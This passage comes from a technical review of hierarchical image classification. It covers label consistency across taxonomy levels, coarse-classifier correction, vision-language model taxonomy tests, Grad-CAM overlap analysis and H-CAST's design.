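| FGVC-Aircraft | Separate CAST | 78.2% | 82.4% | 83.7% | 85.3% |
| CUB-200-2011 | Separate CAST | 81.5% | 83.8% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
| iNaturalist 2021-Mini | TransHP | 58.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% | 70.0% |

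On CUB and iNaturalist, the rival with parent lookup beats H-CAST's reported full-path accuracy. When both models use the lookup, H-CAST is ahead on all four datasets, but only by 1.1 to 2.9 points. The remaining gain is in fine classification. Training on several levels at once may still produce this gain, but it is a different benefit from making the labels agree.

That benefit is also not automatic. A plain ViT with a head for each level had higher fine accuracy than the separate ViT on Living-17 (74.9% versus 72.1%) but lower on CUB (79.4% versus 84.8%). HRN, given larger input images and trained in small batches, beat H-CAST on both CUB and Aircraft, with a full-path accuracy of 91.4% on Aircraft.

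Looking up the parent could make the coarse labels worse. In the ten-photograph example, it would lower coarse accuracy from 80% to 70%, because the two photographs labelled "bird" and "rose" would become "plant". For the separate CAST networks on Living-17, it would lower coarse accuracy by at most 0.7 points and might well raise it. The lookup changes the coarse label only where the two networks disagree, on 8.8% of the photographs. It corrects the coarse label on the 4.1% of all photographs where only the fine label was right. The 0.7-point loss would occur only if it spoiled a correct coarse label on all the remaining disagreements.

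Park and colleagues argue that relying on fine predictions limits accuracy at higher levels, and cite BioCLIP, a model for biological images that takes its coarse labels from its species labels. They report that it scored 78.18% on CUB for each of species, family and order. These identical scores look doubtful, because confusing two species of the same family lowers species accuracy but not family or order accuracy. The scores could only be equal if every species mistake also put the bird in the wrong one of the 13 orders, yet the separate ViTs put 98.5% of the same birds in the right order. The table may repeat the species score at each level, and if so, it isn't evidence against parent lookup.

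### Correcting the fine label with a coarse classifier

A coarse classifier can do more than supply its own label. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, use one to correct the fine label after both networks have finished training. They multiply the probability of each fine class by the probability that the coarse network gives to its parent, then rescale the results to add up to one:

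$$s_i = \frac{q_i\, r_{p(i)}}{\sum_j q_j\, r_{p(j)}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the fine network's probability for class $i$, $p(i)$ is the parent of that class, and $r_{p(i)}$ is the coarse network's probability for the parent.

Suppose the fine network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40 for "rose", 0.35 for "hummingbird", 0.15 for "duck" and 0.10 for "daisy", while the coarse network gives 0.80 for "bird" and 0.20 for "plant". Multiplying each fine probability by the probability of its coarse class gives 0.08, 0.28, 0.12 and 0.02. After rescaling these to sum to 1, "hummingbird" has 0.56 and "rose" has 0.16, so the fine label changes from "rose" to "hummingbird".

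Jain and colleagues prove that if the coarse network's top label is correct, the correction cannot lower the probability of the correct fine class. The denominator is an average of the coarse probabilities, weighted by the fine probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest coarse probability. If the coarse label is correct, that largest probability is the one that multiplies the correct fine class's probability.

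The theorem does not guarantee a correct fine label. The formula multiplies "hummingbird" and "duck" by the same number, so it can never change which of the two ranks higher. It can also replace a correct label with a wrong one when the coarse network is wrong. Suppose the fine network correctly favors "hummingbird" at 0.55 over "rose" at 0.25, but the coarse network gives "bird" 0.20 and "plant" 0.80. The products are 0.11 and 0.20, so the formula changes the label to "rose".

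The formula also keeps a fine label that already agrees with the coarse label, because that class has the highest value in both factors. Only fine labels that contradict the coarse label can change, so the inconsistency rate can fall but not rise, and full-path accuracy cannot fall. The inconsistency rate usually doesn't reach zero, because a confident fine network can still outweigh the coarse one.

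Park and colleagues applied the correction to both sets of separate networks on Living-17, with the following results.

| | Fine accuracy | Full-path accuracy | Inconsistency rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ViTs | 72.1% | 66.2% | 17.1% |
| Separate ViTs, corrected | 71.4% | 67.6% | 9.9% |
| Separate CAST networks | 82.9% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Separate CAST networks, corrected | 83.2% | 81.6% | 5.2% |

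The correction removed around 40% of the contradictions in each case but hardly changed fine accuracy, because it fixed fine labels where the coarse label was right and lost correct ones where the coarse label was wrong. For CAST, the percentages convert to 47 photographs fixed and a net 41 lost. For the ViTs, the correction gained 23 and lost 35. Parent lookup gives higher full-path accuracy in both cases (82.9% for CAST and 72.1% for the ViTs) and needs only one network. Using the correction first and then looking up the parent would give CAST 83.2%, which is six more correct photographs, but would need a second network.

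The correction did better in the tests by Jain and colleagues. On iNaturalist-19, which has 1,010 species in 72 broader groups, it lowered the fine-label error rate from 36.44% to 35.33%. Mistake severity, the average LCA distance among the wrong labels, fell from 2.39 to 2.15. Fine accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.4 points for all nine network designs they tried. The coarse networks may have been more useful there because choosing among 72 groups is much easier than choosing among 1,010 species. Each group contains about 14 species on average, whereas each Living-17 superclass has only two subclasses.

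Using the formula with coarse probabilities summed from the fine network itself barely changed the error rate (36.36%) or severity (2.36), so the gains in both required a second network. The second network mattered less for the ranking of the other guesses. The average LCA distance of the top five guesses fell from 1.97 to 1.44 with the summed probabilities and to 1.33 with the second network. Combining any two networks often raises accuracy, and the main comparisons do not include a pair of fine networks, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the coarse labels.

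The fine label can also correct the coarse one. In *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026), a confident fine prediction overrides the coarse label if the coarse classifier gives too little probability to the fine label's parent. Otherwise the coarse label stays, so some contradictions can remain. Parent lookup is the extreme version of this rule, where the fine label always determines the coarse label.

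### When a separate coarse prediction is still useful

The main argument for a separate coarse label is that some objects can be identified only coarsely, like the distant bird mentioned earlier, whose species nobody can make out. Parag and Wang make a similar argument about surveillance, where mistaking an eagle for a parrot may matter little as long as the system distinguishes birds from drones.

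Parent lookup handles some of these cases, because "parrot" still maps to "bird". It fails when the most probable fine label is on another branch. Suppose a classifier spreads 0.72 evenly over twelve species of bird and gives "drone" the remaining 0.28. Each species gets 0.06, so the top fine label is "drone". Adding up the species probabilities gives the correct coarse label, "bird", which the system could report without naming a species. This does not require a separate coarse classifier, but one becomes useful when it can recognise the bird from evidence that the fine classifier has not learned to use.

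Full-path accuracy gives no credit for a correct coarse label when the fine label is wrong. If a model labels a distant hummingbird "bird" and "duck", it scores zero for that image, the same as if it had answered "plant" and "rose". To test the distant-bird argument, a benchmark would need photographs in which the species is unclear and a way to score a model that answers only "bird".

The case for coarse training labels is stronger when fine labels are scarce. Many people can recognise a bird, but naming its species may take an expert. Jain and colleagues simulated this scarcity by keeping the coarse labels for all the iNaturalist-19 training images but the species labels for only ten images per species. A network trained only on the species labels was right 24.8% of the time, and correcting its predictions with a network trained on the coarse labels raised this to 33.3%.

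However, most of the benefit of the coarse labels came from training the fine network on them, without a separate coarse prediction. When Jain and colleagues trained the fine network on both kinds of label, using summed probabilities for the coarse ones, its accuracy reached 51.4%. Adding the coarse network's correction raised it to 54.9%. When every image had a species label, the same combined training slightly increased the error rate, from 36.4% to 37.6%.

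A coarse output may also help with objects that have no fine label. Parag and Wang suggest that a tool for detecting violence in films could recognise a lightsaber as a weapon even if "lightsaber" was not among its training categories. Such recognition may be unreliable, however, since networks trained on superclass labels in BREEDS lost 29 to 46 points of accuracy on unfamiliar subclasses.

Separate coarse and fine predictions can also warn of errors, because a disagreement between them is visible without knowing the correct answer. Parent lookup removes this warning. For the separate CAST networks on Living-17, the fine label was right on 86% of the photographs where the two labels agreed but on only 46% of those where they disagreed. For the separate ViTs, the figures were 80% and 34%. A system could send the images with conflicting labels to a person, although a low probability from the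 fine network alone might identify many of the same images.

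## Do vision-language models keep their labels consistent?

Vision-language models learn from images together with text, so they can label an image with any category that has a name. In the tests below, their labels at different levels of a hierarchy often conflict. *The LLM Bottleneck* gives the example of a model that correctly identified a turtle but classed it as a mammal rather than a reptile.

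### How CLIP chooses a label

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the lists for an image and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar. To label a photograph, the user writes a short text for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a hummingbird", and CLIP picks the label whose text is most similar to the image:

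$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \frac{u(x)\cdot v(t_k)}{\lVert u(x)\rVert\,\lVert v(t_k)\rVert}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the list for image $x$, and $v(t_k)$ is the list for the text of label $k$. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The method works for new labels without further training.

For a coarse label, the user repeats the procedure with coarse names. Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.31 with "hummingbird", 0.26 with "rose", 0.24 with "plant" and 0.22 with "bird". CLIP will label it "hummingbird" at the fine level and "plant" at the coarse level, because its score for "bird" depends only on the image and the text "bird", not on its scores for the various kinds of bird. CLIP may have learned from captions that "hummingbird" and "bird" go together, but its training doesn't penalize scores that break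 the taxonomy. Captions may also give it fewer examples of general terms, since someone who posts a photograph of a hummingbird has little reason to add that it is a bird.

Park and colleagues tested CLIP on the four BREEDS tasks. On Entity-13, which in their version has 13 coarse and 130 fine classes, CLIP got both labels right for only about half of the photographs. Sometimes it got only the coarse label right, as when it labelled a photograph of a monitor "equipment" and "miniskirt". At other times it got only the fine label right, which their own model, H-CAST, rarely did.

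The comparison gives H-CAST an advantage because it was trained on these categories, while CLIP was given only their names. But a correct fine label with a wrong coarse one is a failure regardless of the comparison, because CLIP had recognised the object. Looking up the fine label's parent in the hierarchy would correct every such case.

### One question per level

Chatbots that accept images work differently. A visual encoder turns the image into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A small network called a projector converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer. The system could in principle use what it learned from text about hummingbirds to infer that the one in the picture is a bird.

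*The LLM Bottleneck* tests this with about a million multiple-choice questions on birds, plants, animals, food and artefacts, based on six taxonomies from four image collections. Each image has one question per taxonomy level, such as which order a bird belongs to, with four options from that level. To make the questions hard, the researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to pick the three wrong labels that best matched the image. CLIP-style models answered by choosing whichever of the same four labels was most similar to the image.

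The table shows fine accuracy and full-path accuracy. The bird images come from CUB-200-2011 and have four levels of labels, the plant images come from iNaturalist 2021 and have six, and the artefact images come from ImageNet and have up to seven. The number at the end of a Qwen or LLaVA name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| | Birds, fine | Birds, full path | Plants, fine | Plants, full path | Artefacts, fine | Artefacts, full path |
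|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 44.2% | 11.5% | 27.5% | 4.5% | 80.8% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.5% | 43.8% | 41.6% | 17.7% | 85.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.0% | 66.4% | 55.0% | 32.8% | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.6% | 57.3% | 42.6% | 19.2% | 84.0% | 25.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 82.0% | 63.0% | 35.5% | 86.1% | 27.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 80.4% | 4.3% | 28.1% | 0.2% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
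| BioCLIP 2 | 92.9% | 55.8% | 95.3% | 37.9% | 55.5% | 1.4% |

Every model was less accurate when it had to get the whole path right. OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, identified four-fifths of the birds but got all four levels right for only 4%. Larger Qwen2.5 models did better than smaller ones on the birds and plants. Newer models were not always better than older ones. Qwen3-VL-32B scored lower on plants than Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which got the whole path right for 24.6% of them. The study's newest models date from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so these results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do.

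Full-path accuracy also falls because a longer path has more levels to get wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 80.2% of the plant questions correctly. If its mistakes at the six levels had been independent, its full-path accuracy would have been at most $0.802^6$, or about 27%. It was actually 32.8%. For the birds, the same calculation gives at most 65%, and the model scored 66.4%. Its answers were therefore only slightly more correlated across levels than independent answers would be.

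Parent lookup would help here too, raising GPT-4o from 35.5% to 63.0% on plants. It would not help someone who asks a chatbot only whether an animal is a reptile.

### How the options change the score

The scores depend heavily on which wrong options the model is given. *The LLM Bottleneck* also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with randomly chosen wrong options and with no options.

| Wrong options | Birds, fine | Birds, full path | Plants, fine | Plants, full path |
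|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.2% | 82.3% | 93.8% | 70.1% |
| Similar to the image | 65.5% | 43.8% | 41.6% | 17.7% |
| None offered | 22.0% | 9.4% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The same model identified 4% or 94% of the plants, depending on the format. Random options make the question much easier, since a model that can recognise an orchid can rule out a moss, a fern and a pine without knowing any species of orchid. Without options, a model may name the plant correctly but at the wrong level, so that score may be too low. The gap between fine and full-path accuracy appears in all three formats, but its size depends partly on the test format.

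Splitting each bird question into four yes-or-no questions lowered full-path accuracy to 16.2%. The researchers counted an answer as wrong unless the model said yes to exactly one option. The usual format doesn't require this, because the model can compare the options and pick the best.

Choosing wrong options by similarity creates a different problem. The three labels SigLIP is most likely to confuse with the right one are always among the options, so it can answer correctly only if it would have picked the right species from all 5,388. Its score of 12.7% on animal species is about half of what guessing would achieve, but this does not mean it is worse than chance at recognizing species. OpenCLIP is probably affected in the same way, because it resembles SigLIP.

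The choice of options can also leak the answer. Whenever SigLIP assigns at least three wrong labels a higher similarity to the image than the right one, the right answer is the option with the lowest similarity. A model trained on enough such questions could learn to avoid the option that seems to match the image best, and its score would rise without any new knowledge of species.

The answer options in a question about one level can also help a model with other levels. Li, Zheng and Ling (2026), in *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning*, trained a model to list a plant's whole lineage before answering a question about one level. The lineages were generally more accurate when the question was about a finer level, probably because the names of four similar species narrow down the lineage more than the names of four phyla do.

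### Instruments and musical instruments

Another problem with the artefact scores is that many of the categories overlap. Under "device", WordNet lists "machine", "instrument", "musical instrument" and "mechanism" as siblings. If a question about a guitar offers both "instrument" and "musical instrument", both answers are right but only one counts. *The LLM Bottleneck* used GPT-4o to look for such pairs and removed or changed the categories judged faulty.

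Some ambiguous questions remained. Li and colleagues found that one question about a desktop computer included "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" among its options, but the answer key accepted only "machine". They left the ImageNet taxonomies out of their own tests because of this ambiguity and because the taxonomies' levels have no names or definitions.

Text-only questions give an idea of how much this matters. *The LLM Bottleneck* replaced each image with the name of the object and asked for the object's category at each higher level. The table shows full-path accuracy on the two ImageNet taxonomies.

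| | Animals | Artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.2% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 84.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 42.3% |

Stronger models did better on the animals, but none got past about 42% on the artefacts. A shared limit across different models suggests that the answer key is at fault. The researchers also suggest that artefact photographs often show several objects, so a question about the broad category might lead a model to answer about the wrong one. That may lower the image scores further but can't explain the text-only scores. The artefact results are therefore poor evidence of the models' abilities, and the biological taxonomies are a better guide.

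### Is the language model to blame?

*The LLM Bottleneck* argues that open-source models fail at these questions because their language models don't know the taxonomies. The researchers reached this conclusion by ruling out other parts of the system as the cause.

They first varied the wording of the questions. Naming the level, asking the model to think step by step and giving it worked examples made little difference. Adding the whole bird taxonomy to the question lowered the full-path accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images from 43.7% to 32.5%, but raised it from 66.3% to 74.8% in the text-only version. The model still got a quarter of the lineages wrong in that version even though the question contained the correct ones, so ignorance of the taxonomy cannot explain those errors.

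Next they tested whether the visual information reached the language model. They trained a linear classifier for each level on the visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, taken after the visual encoder, after the projector and in the last layer of the language model. At all three points the classifiers beat the full system on both fine and full-path accuracy, for birds and for plants, even though they had to choose among all the labels while the full system chose among four.

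This shows that the visual tokens keep enough detail to separate the species. But the classifiers had trained on labelled photographs of the same species, ten for each plant. The full system had no such training and may never have learned which pattern goes with which Latin name. The weak point could therefore be either the language model's knowledge of the taxonomy or the link between a plant's appearance and its name.

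The text-only questions test that knowledge directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got the whole path right for 63.9% of the birds and 64.2% of the plants, and the other small open models did worse. The original language models mostly scored the same or lower before any training on images, so image training had not erased the knowledge. This is the best evidence for the claim, since a model that cannot place a blue jay in its order from the name will have more difficulty doing so from a photograph.

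The researchers then compared each model's text-only scores with its image scores divided by fine accuracy. The correlations for the small open models were between 0.86 and 0.91. But each correlation is based on only five taxonomies, and the 95% interval for 0.86 runs from slightly below zero to 0.99. Deep or vague taxonomies would also lower both scores, whatever the cause. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.80, even though its text-only score for birds was 98.8% and the researchers doubt that language is its weak point.

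They also trained linear classifiers on the language model's features for plant names. These recovered the lineages almost perfectly, and the researchers concluded that the model contains the taxonomy but fails to use it when it answers. A simpler explanation is that the classifiers recognised the genus from the name and learned the rest of the lineage from their own training labels. This would work even if the language model contained no taxonomy, because a plant's Latin name starts with its genus and the plants used for training and testing shared all the higher categories.

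### What fine-tuning shows

The last step was to fine-tune (further train) Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about 3,771 of the 4,271 plant species. Fine-tuning changed only the language model. One version was trained on questions with photographs, and another on the same questions with species names instead. The table shows the results for plants, with the larger model for comparison. The last column is full-path accuracy divided by fine accuracy, which is the share of photographs with a correctly identified species for which the model also got the full path right.

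| | Text-only, full path | Images, full path | Images, full path when the species is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 64.2% | 17.7% | 42% |
| Fine-tuned on text | 87.7% | 21.8% | 52% |
| Fine-tuned on images | 84.9% | 29.3% | 62% |
| Original 72B model | 87.8% | 32.8% | 60% |

Fine-tuning on images improved the text-only score by 20.7 points and the image score by 11.7. *The LLM Bottleneck* treats the larger gain on text as confirmation that the language model is the bottleneck. For birds, however, the gain was slightly larger on images (2.4 points compared with 2.3). The larger gain on text is also evidence against a bottleneck in the literal sense, because widening one should improve the whole system by a similar amount.

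Fine-tuning on text is the more direct test, because it taught the model the lineages of most of the plants it was tested on. The text-only score rose by 23.5 points, but the image score rose by only 4.1. Even when the model identified the species correctly, it got the rest of the path right only about half the time. Three of the four models in the table had text-only scores between 85% and 88%, but their image scores ranged from 22% to 33%.

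Missing knowledge is therefore only part of the problem for the open models. They also don't reliably use the species they can identify when the question is about its family or order. A trial by Li and colleagues supports this. They trained a model to write out a plant's lineage from kingdom down to species. When it got the species right, the rest of the lineage was right 79.1% of the time. For the same photographs, a model trained with the correct species name in the question got the whole lineage right 99.5% of the time. The first model had already written the higher categories by the time it named the species.

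*The LLM Bottleneck* limits its claim to open-source models and acknowledges in its supplement that the claim could place too much blame on language models. The paper also suggests that some methods might work without adding to the model's knowledge of taxonomies.

### Naming the species first

Li and colleagues' main method, VL-Taxon, has the model identify the species before it answers the question. In the first stage, the model reasons from the broadest category to the narrowest and names the species without seeing any answer options. In the second, it receives that name along with the original question, reasons through the levels again and chooses an answer.

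They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on plants only. Half of the species served for ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and the other half for reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own answers. For each question it produced eight answers, each of which earned one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. The training compares each answer's total reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

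$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Answers become more likely when $A_i$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. The table gives full-path accuracy. The row for parent lookup shows the method's fine accuracy.

| | Plants | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 17.7% | 19.4% | 43.8% |
| VL-Taxon without the first stage | 49.6% | 34.6% | 54.6% |
| VL-Taxon | 63.0% | 43.7% | 60.7% |
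| VL-Taxon with parent lookup | 74.4% | 60.7% | 70.9% |
| Original 72B model | 32.8% | 35.7% | 66.4% |

VL-Taxon beat a model ten times its size on plants and animals, though not on birds. Training accounts for most of the improvement, and naming the species first adds 6 to 13 points. Part of the gain comes from identifying more species, but among plants with the right species, the share with a complete path also rose, from 44% to 85%. Parent lookup would still be 10 to 17 points better than the second stage on all three taxonomies, so the second stage makes more sense when no table of the taxonomy is available.

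Surprisingly, accuracy at naming animal species rose from about 41% to 61%, even though the fine-tuning included no animals. Li and colleagues believe that the model learned a way of reasoning that carries over to other organisms. It may also have become better at using what it had already learned about animals. Or it may have learned patterns in the question format, including the leak described above if the training questions had the same kind of wrong options. Testing the model with options chosen by another method would help distinguish these explanations.

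Li and colleagues tested a simpler version of the idea by fine-tuning the model to list every level before answering, without reinforcement learning or a separate first stage. Full-path accuracy reached 57.5% on plants but fell from 19.9% to 4.3% on animals. The model had learned to begin every lineage with "Plantae", the plant kingdom.

### Borrowing features from a biology model

He, Tan and Peng (2026), in *Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models*, tried to change the chatbot's internal features instead. Their method, TARA, uses BioCLIP 2, a model trained on images of organisms paired with their taxonomic names. During training, one penalty pulls the chatbot's visual tokens towards BioCLIP 2's features for the same image. Another pulls the features behind the first word of the answer towards BioCLIP 2's features for the correct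 label at the taxonomic level being asked about. Both penalties use cosine similarity, and small extra networks translate between the two models' features. These steps alternate with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. After training, the chatbot runs without BioCLIP 2.

He and colleagues tested two small models after training them on one image for each of 9,659 plant and animal species. The table gives full-path accuracy.

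| | Original | Reinforcement learning only | With TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, plants | 6.5% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, animals | 7.2% | 8.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, plants | 10.9% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, animals | 16.7% | 22.0% | 24.0% |

TARA added 1.6 to 3.6 points over reinforcement learning alone, but the models still got most paths wrong. BioCLIP 2 may be a limited teacher for this purpose. It is excellent at recognising species, but it got the full path right for only 37.9% of the plants in the four-choice tests.

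He and colleagues also tested insects from field expeditions in Central and South America, including species that may be new to science. The F1 score combines how often the model's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds. For the new species, TARA raised the F1 score for identifying the order from 23.3% to 33.5%, but the score for the family only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The size of these gains is uncertain because the scores without TARA are identical, to two decimal places, for known and new species. Two different sets of photographs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so at least one set of scores without TARA is probably wrong.

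## Do coarse and fine labels rest on the same part of the image?

To find out whether coarse and fine labels rest on the same part of an image, researchers have mostly used heat maps, which mark the regions that contribute to each label. Comparing the labels alone isn't enough, because two correct labels can still come from different parts of the image. The maps suggest that coarse and fine labels sometimes come from different objects, but they are weaker evidence that this is why the labels contradict each other.

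### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, shows which parts of an image support a chosen label. It starts from the output of a late convolutional layer, where each feature still has a value for every part of the image. In ResNet-50, a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels produces a 7 by 7 grid of values for each of 2,048 features.

Let $A^j_{uv}$ be the value of feature $j$ in cell $(u,v)$, and $Z$ the number of cells. Grad-CAM gives each feature a weight, which is how much the label's score $f_k$ would change if the feature rose slightly in one cell, averaged over all the cells:

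$$\alpha^k_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial A^j_{uv}}$$

It then adds up the weighted grids, replaces negative totals with zero, and stretches the result over the photograph:

$$M_k(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j \alpha^k_j A^j_{uv}\Big)$$

Suppose one cell covers a wheel and another covers some feathers. A wheel feature has the value 4 in the first cell and 0 in the second, and a feather feature has the value 0 in the first and 3 in the second. If the weights for "motor vehicle" are 0.5 for the wheel feature and −0.2 for the feather feature, its map shows 2.0 over the wheel and nothing over the feathers. The map for "feather boa", with weights of −0.1 and 0.6, shows nothing over the wheel and 1.8 over the feathers.

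ResNet-50 averages each grid to get the feature $\phi_j$ in the score formula, so $\alpha^k_j$ is $w_{kj}/Z$. Before negative values are set to zero, the map therefore gives each cell's exact contribution to the label's score, and the cells add up to that score minus the constant $b_k$. In networks with more layers between the grids and the score, the map only approximates these contributions.

### A bicycle and a feather boa

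Park and colleagues give an example image whose correct coarse label is "neckwear" and correct fine label is "feather boa". The coarse head attends to a bicycle and predicts "motor vehicle", while the fine head attends to a different area and predicts "feather boa".

If the maps are right, the two labels describe different objects, so this contradiction doesn't show that the model is confused about what kind of thing a boa is. The coarse label is still wrong, because the object it describes is a bicycle, which has no motor. If the bicycle had been a motorcycle, both labels would have been true of the photograph, but they would still have counted as a contradiction in the inconsistency rate because ImageNet gives each picture only one label.

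*Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* gives a similar example, using a heat-map method designed for transformers. For a photograph of a person with a saxophone, one model returned "clothing", "headwear" and "saxophone", and its heat map highlighted the person's shoulder. The researchers chose both examples to illustrate the problem, so they aren't evidence of how common it is.

### Do the maps overlap less when labels are wrong?

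In *Learning Hierarchical Semantic Classification by Grounding on Consistent Image Segmentations*, an early version of the H-CAST paper, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024) suggested that contradictions arise because the classifiers attend to different regions of the image. The later version tests this with photographs from Entity-30 on FGN, the model whose fine features also feed its coarse head. Entity-30's test set has 6,000 images, but the paper does not say how many it used.

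The overlap score counts the pixels where the Grad-CAM maps for both levels exceed a small threshold:

$$O = \sum_{u,v}\mathbf{1}\big[M_{\text{coarse}}(u,v) > 0.001\ \text{ and }\ M_{\text{fine}}(u,v) > 0.001\big]$$

A second score is the correlation between the two maps within those pixels. It is 1 if the maps rise and fall together and 0 if their values have no linear relationship.

| | Overlap | Correlation |
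|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 0.51 ± 0.20 | 0.70 ± 0.26 |
| Only the coarse label right | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.02 ± 0.40 |
| Only the fine label right | 0.36 ± 0.18 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

The maps agreed most when both labels were right, but the groups' scores were far from separate. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an overlap of 0.35 would best divide the first two rows, and about a fifth of each group would still fall on the wrong side.

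The overlap score also depends on how much of the image each map covers. The reported values are fractions, presumably of the image, although the formula gives a count. Two maps that each cover a random 70% of an image would overlap on about 49% of it, and two that each cover 50% would overlap on about 25%. Those figures are close to the first two rows, so broader maps could produce the same difference without being any better aligned. The low threshold makes this more likely because it counts even faint areas. The correlation score is less affected by coverage and shows a larger difference.

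A more serious problem is that the table sorts images by whether the labels are right, not by whether they agree. The two labels always contradict each other when only the fine label is right, but they can be consistent when only the coarse label is right, as when a hummingbird is labeled "bird" and "duck". If attending to different regions were the main cause of contradictions, the maps should agree least when only the fine label is right, but they agree more in that group than when only the coarse label is right.

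In the early version of the paper, Park and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with two heads on iNaturalist 2018, which has 14 broad groups and 8,142 species. Both labels were right for 51.8% of the photographs, only the coarse label for 42.1%, and only the fine label for 1.3%. The paper described both kinds of half-right answer as inconsistent, but only the 1.3% are certain to be, because a wrong species can still belong to the right group. H-CAST raised the share with both labels right to 65.0%, mostly by identifying more species correctly.

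Even a strong correlation between overlap and accuracy would not show that one causes the other, because both could depend on how simple the image is. A photograph of one large bird against a plain sky is easy to label and contains only one object for both heads to use. A cluttered photograph makes errors more likely and contains more objects, so the two heads may rely on different ones.

### What a heat map can hide

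Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that raise one label's score, but a classifier chooses a label by comparing scores. Suppose a bird's body adds 5 to the scores of both "hummingbird" and "duck", while a feeder adds 1 to "hummingbird" only. The map for "hummingbird" will be brightest over the body, even though only the feeder makes "hummingbird" score higher than "duck".

The map for "bird" would probably be brightest over the body too. The two maps would then overlap almost completely, even though the coarse label depended on the bird and the choice of species depended on the feeder. High overlap therefore doesn't prove visual consistency. Applying Grad-CAM to the difference between the two species' scores would highlight the feeder in this example, because the body's contributions would cancel out.

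The maps are also imprecise about location. Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels, which can easily contain both a beak and the feeder it is touching. The values in a cell also depend on pixels outside its block, because each convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring positions. A bright area over the bird doesn't show whether the network used its shape, its colour or the texture of its feathers.

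Researchers can check a saliency map by changing the image regions it highlights. If the map highlights a bicycle, but the coarse head still returns "motor vehicle" after the bicycle is painted out, the map was misleading. *Salient ImageNet* used this approach when it added noise to the regions linked to the house finch label. Park and colleagues' overlap scores only compare two maps, so they can't show whether either is right.

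### How H-CAST works

H-CAST tries to make the labels share a region through the design of the network. It adapts the CAST network and works as follows.

1. An algorithm called SEEDS divides the image into 196 superpixels, which are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An ordinary vision transformer would use square tiles, which can cut across the edge of an object.
2. The network turns each superpixel into a token, a list of numbers. It adds a class token, which gathers information from the rest of the image for use in classification. The tokens then pass through a series of transformer blocks, where they exchange information.
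3. Between groups of blocks, a step called graph pooling merges segments with similar features. The number of segments falls from 196 to 64, then 32, 16 and 8. A wing, a head and a tail might be separate among the 32 segments but form one bird among the 8.
4. A linear head predicts the fine label from the class token at an earlier stage, when the segments are small. Other heads predict the coarser labels later, when the segments are larger.

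The network learns to group segments from the image labels alone, by minimizing the sum of the cross-entropy losses at every level. Because it predicts the coarse label from features that have already passed through the fine stage, training on a coarse mistake also adjusts the earlier layers.

H-CAST predicts the finest labels with the fewest layers, on the theory that fine labels need fine detail. Alsallakh and colleagues used the reverse order in AlexNet, where the early branches predicted broad groups.

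### The tree-path loss

A second training penalty is meant to keep the labels on one path of the taxonomy. The model joins the scores from all the levels into one list and applies a single softmax to it, so that labels at different levels share a total probability of one. The target $Y$ gives an equal share to each correct label. With three levels, "bird", "hummingbird" and "green hermit" should each get one-third. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this target and the model's probabilities $P$:

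$$L_{\text{TK}} = \sum_i Y_i \log\frac{Y_i}{P_i}$$

Training minimises $L_{\text{HS}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{TK}}$, where $L_{\text{HS}}$ is the sum of the cross-entropy losses.

Suppose there are two levels, and the model gives "bird" 0.40 and "hummingbird" 0.10. The penalty is 0.92. If the model gives each label 0.25, the total is still 0.50, but the penalty falls to 0.69. The loss therefore favours models that are about equally confident in the correct label at each level.

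Park and colleagues say this loss penalises predictions that don't fit the taxonomy, but it does so only indirectly. In both cases the other 0.50 could go to "plant" and "rose", which agree, or to "plant" and "duck", which don't, and the penalty would be the same. The loss rewards correct labels, which always agree, but doesn't distinguish wrong labels that agree from those that clash.

The results on Living-17 fit this reading. Adding the tree-path loss to the cross-entropy losses raised full-path accuracy from 84.2% to 85.1%, but it also raised the inconsistency rate from 2.6% to 3.2%. The rise in inconsistency amounts to only about ten photographs and may be due to chance, but the added loss showed no sign of reducing contradictions.

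### What the aircraft tests show

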